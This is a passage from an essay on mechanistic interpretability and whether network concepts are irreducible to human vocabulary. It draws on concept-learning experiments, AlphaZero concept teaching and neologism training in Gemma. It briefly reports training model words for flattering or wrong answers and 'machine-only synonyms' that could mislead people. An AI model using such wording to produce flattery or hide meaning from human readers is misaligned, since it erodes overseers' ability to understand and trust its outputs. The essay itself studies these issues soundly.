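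Rule VI is parity again. With XOR as a primitive, it is shorter than rules III and IV, yet people found it the hardest of the six. Feldman concluded that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity" and not a human peculiarity. The last column of the table is a reason to doubt that, because the lengths fit people's difficulties only in a language without XOR. The result therefore looks more like a fact about people. (In a later study, Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also gave a good account of how people learn two-dimensional categories.)

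Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this dependence on the language to study which language people think in. If different languages make different rules short, the mistakes people make while learning are evidence about which one they use. The team asked 1,596 people to work out what "wudsy" meant in an alien language. Each participant saw 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes, guessed which shapes were wudsy, and got the right answers after each set. The team tested 108 rules for the word's meaning, from "blue" to "same shape as exactly one other blue object".

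The team then simulated a learner who considers rules that fit the answers so far and prefers those with short expressions in a given language. They adjusted the simulation on one sequence of examples for each rule and tested its predictions on another. For rules that need only Boolean logic, the results were:

| Language of the simulated learner | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, "implies" and "if and only if" | 88% |
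| AND, OR and NOT | 87% |
| OR of ANDs | 89% |
| NOR only | 85% |
| NAND only | 84% |
| The language in the first row, with no preference for short rules | 77% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | 55% |

NAND, which means "not both", can express every Boolean rule, but clumsily. For example, "A or B" becomes (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B). By the team's main statistical measure, the languages with a single primitive did significantly worse than the richer ones. But the best four languages could not be told apart statistically, and even NAND alone came within four percentage points of the first row. For the full set of rules, including ones that need words like "every" and "exists", the best language explained 66%. Adding primitives that range over properties, as in "there is some colour that all of them share", made the predictions worse.

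So these experiments rule out some languages but don't single one out. They also test only the logical connectives. Every language compared already included "blue", "circle" and "largest size", because the experimenters had designed the objects around those features. We have no comparable evidence about the primitives behind "pedestrian". Piantadosi and colleagues also point out that adults may have learned some of their primitives.

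Neither experiment bears on whether human vocabularies track the structure of the world, because the amoebas and the alien word were invented. A better argument that they do is that people mostly succeed when they use everyday concepts to predict things. Lewis's natural properties and Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are two accounts of what such concepts might be tracking. But success in predicting everyday things such as dogs and weather is weak evidence about which concepts would describe the inside of a network well.

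### Concepts that networks might not share with people

AlphaZero is a useful test case because it learned chess without any human games, so it can't have copied its concepts from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. A similar overlap in a language model would be less telling, since it learned from text people wrote.

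A network may use some concepts that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept "alien" if a network's computation depends on it and no translation or teaching could make it comprehensible to people. They call the opposite hope explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a certain class, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. In both forms, people may take as long as they need and use good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

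Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture that mechanistic interpretability needs, and say they don't argue that it is true. They also leave the class of intelligences undefined. They model the conjecture on the universality of computers, each of which can simulate any other. This comparison shows why the conjecture needs a limit on length or time, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can simulate any network. The network with 261,010 weights that finds the second-largest number takes about 522,000 operations per answer. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, day and night, would have the answer in two months but would understand the network no better than before.

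Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, seem to take the opposite view. They assume that people and networks divide the world into different concepts, and expect the difference to grow as networks become better than people at more tasks. One of their examples is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think the general idea behind it is still unknown. They propose that researchers coin new words for such ideas.

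They also answer the objection that existing words are enough. They concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to reuse. Someone without the word "house" could still describe one, but would have trouble with "houseboat" and "courthouse".

This is an argument about length. A new word, like any shared primitive, saves more length than its definition adds if people use it often enough. The proposal is therefore compatible with explanatory optimism, which allows people to learn new concepts. The two would conflict only over a concept that nobody could learn from any definition or set of examples. Hewitt and colleagues mention a possible example, the tiny input changes that make a network fail for no reason people can see.

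### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn a network's unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero plans by exploring many possible continuations of a game and picking one. They represented each candidate concept as a direction in AlphaZero's hidden states that scored higher at every step of the chosen continuation than at the same step of a rejected one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest weights, which tends to use few units.

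They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They found an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty:** They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction better from AlphaZero's own games than from games between people. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

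Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small pawn move that made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who saw it called the provocation "clever".

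The grandmasters' gain may not come entirely from the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply look harder for strange moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and learned much less. They had no such comparison group for the grandmasters.

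The grandmasters may also have learned more than their scores show. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), in an earlier version, reports that they often wrote AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. It also describes one grandmaster who apparently failed to learn to value space and active pieces above winning back a pawn. This player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards because the opponent could try to keep the extra material.

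The study is decent evidence that some concepts in a network are new to people and still learnable. It is much weaker evidence for explanatory optimism, which concerns most or all of what matters in a network. The pupils were among the best players alive, and the filter had removed nearly all the candidate concepts before any person saw them. Many of the removed candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns that fit a single position, but nobody tested whether people could learn the rest.

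The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without being told what they were, and the researchers warn that their own verbal descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. This is a problem for anyone who wants to count the length of the dictionary. A person can learn a primitive without being able to write down its definition, which leaves no text to measure.

### Words that models understand

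Researchers have tested the proposal to coin words mainly on language models, not on people. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer.

In a small demonstration, they asked a version of Google's model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly picked number. When they used a new word meaning roughly "different from your usual answer", the guesses varied much more.

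A larger test followed in October 2025. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma words for seven kinds of answer, including flattering ones, wrong ones and ones a single sentence long. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. They scored each method by how far it moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the examples used in training:

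| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| Gemma's own long description of the word | 83% |
| The first synonym Gemma gave | 25% |
| The best of its synonyms | 39% |

On average, a paragraph of ordinary English therefore did nearly as well as the new word, and a single existing word did much worse. That fits the concession that existing words can convey the same meaning at greater length. But one of the seven new words meant answers that use "like" far too often, with "like" making up about 9% of all words. Gemma's description closed only 32% of the gap, although the meaning fits in half a sentence. A researcher who had only that description might have concluded that the concept was hard to put into words.

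Gemma also suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave shorter answers, with its median falling from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it means "brief" to both models but not to people. An explanation that one model wrote in such words could be short and accurate for another model but still mislead a person.

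These experiments also started from concepts that people had chosen. They show that models can learn new words from people. The grandmaster study comes closer to answering the harder question of whether people can learn useful words for a model's own concepts.

### A vocabulary that keeps growing

A mathematician in 1700 knew about sines and cosines but had neither Fourier analysis nor group theory. Both are now ordinary parts of a mathematics degree, and both helped researchers shorten their accounts of networks that do modular addition. Software libraries extend the vocabulary even faster, because a Python programmer can call a Fourier transform by name without being able to write one.

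"Irreducible in human vocabulary" therefore needs either a date or a wider sense of "vocabulary". With a date, the phrase covers the concepts people have now. The wider sense would include every concept somebody could learn from a definition within a stated limit of bits. Any definition a person can finish reading is finite, so it fits within some such limit.

For a reader, though, the main burden of a definition is the time it takes to learn, which depends on what the reader already knows. The formula for the discrete Fourier transform fits on one line, but learning to use it might take an afternoon for someone who works with complex numbers every day and a year for someone who stopped studying mathematics at 16. Like the bits in a dictionary, that time is worth spending only if the concept helps with enough mechanisms.

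### Reading time and memory

No change of vocabulary removes the limit on how much a person can read. Suzuki and Wang's estimate of 14 years for 56 billion bits implies a speed of about 127 bits a second, or 16 characters. At that speed, and with 2,000 hours in a working year, the descriptions discussed so far would take this long to read once:

| Description | Size | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
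| The explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt | 1 kilobyte | 1 minute |
| The *LambdaLisp* interpreter | 163,654 bits | 21 minutes |
| An image classifier with 100,000 weights | 3.2 million bits | 7 hours |
| A program a thousand times shorter than a terabyte of weights | 1 gigabyte | almost 9 working years |
| The terabyte of weights | 8 trillion bits | almost 9,000 working years |

Suppose the shortest program for a language model takes up a gigabyte in some base language. This is a guess, and nobody can prove it for a particular model. By the invariance theorem, a new language with an interpreter of at most 100,000 bits would shorten almost nine years of reading by at most 13 minutes. A new vocabulary that made the program readable would need a dictionary nearly as long as the program, and somebody would have to learn that dictionary.

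The times in the table are minimums. Someone could read all 100,000 of the image classifier's weights in a day and learn nothing about how it works, partly because few people would remember the first page by the time they reached the last. In the best-fitting simulations of the wudsy experiment, an example ten steps back counted only about a tenth as much as a recent one, even though correct answers to earlier sets stayed on the screen. Teaching also takes time. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster only four puzzles per concept at each stage because a single puzzle could take so long to analyse.

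Notes, software and colleagues help. A thousand people could read a gigabyte program in about 18 hours if each took a different part. But each would know only a thousandth of it, and somebody would still have to work out how the parts affect one another.

### Irreducible for whom, and for what purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts its reader starts with and on what the reader wants to do. A person who wants to steer a model roughly can accept an account that would be useless for guaranteeing its safety. Irreducibility depends on the same things, so a claim that a network is irreducible is incomplete until a purpose specifies who the readers are, how long they have, and how large an error they can tolerate. For example, a hospital might say that a network is irreducible for its purposes if its engineers could not learn an account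 that is right on 99% of cases, along with any new concepts they would need, within three months.

A claim can be relative to a standard without being arbitrary, so a relativist can't dismiss the hospital's standard merely because it is one among many. A 300-kilogram stone is too heavy for one person to lift. That claim is relative to human strength and doesn't apply to cranes, but it is still a fact that matters to anyone planning to move the stone by hand. Likewise, once the hospital has specified who must understand the account, how much time they have and how much error is acceptable, whether a suitable account exists doesn't depend on anyone's taste in description languages. If none exists, the hospital has to rely on something else, such as testing, monitoring, or restricting what the network may decide.

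The standard still depends on which people are meant. The grandmasters ranked in the top 0.004% of international players, and a club player may be unable to learn a concept that one of them can learn from four puzzles. Similarly, an explanation that satisfies an interpretability researcher may be useless to a judge.

A failed search is much better evidence that particular people can't find an account than that no account exists. Suppose the claim is that a certain kind of engineering team, using today's tools, can't find one in three months. If several such teams try for three months and fail, they have tested the claim almost directly. A low detection rate is no longer an objection, because the claim is about what these teams can find.

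People can fail to find an account that they would easily understand. In the wudsy experiment, only a few participants reached high accuracy on the rule "exactly one element is blue" (which makes every object in a set wudsy if the set contains exactly one blue object), but anyone who reads the rule understands it immediately. The participants' failure shows only that the rule is hard to discover from examples. A team that can't find an account of a network might likewise understand one within minutes if somebody else supplied it.

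The supplier may now be an AI system, like the two language models that translated the small Breakout network into Python. If people had failed to find a readable account of such a network, that would have reflected the limits of their own abilities, and they would have been wrong to say that none existed. AI systems can also take in far more text than people can, so a model might be able to use an account that is too long for any person.

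Whether that would satisfy the hospital depends on what it needs. If it needs to know how often the network is wrong, it can run an extracted program beside the network, or check a proof by machine as Gross and colleagues did, without anyone having to understand the explanation. But if a doctor has to judge whether the network's grounds for refusing a treatment are acceptable, the doctor has to understand those grounds, so a description that only another model can follow would not be enough.
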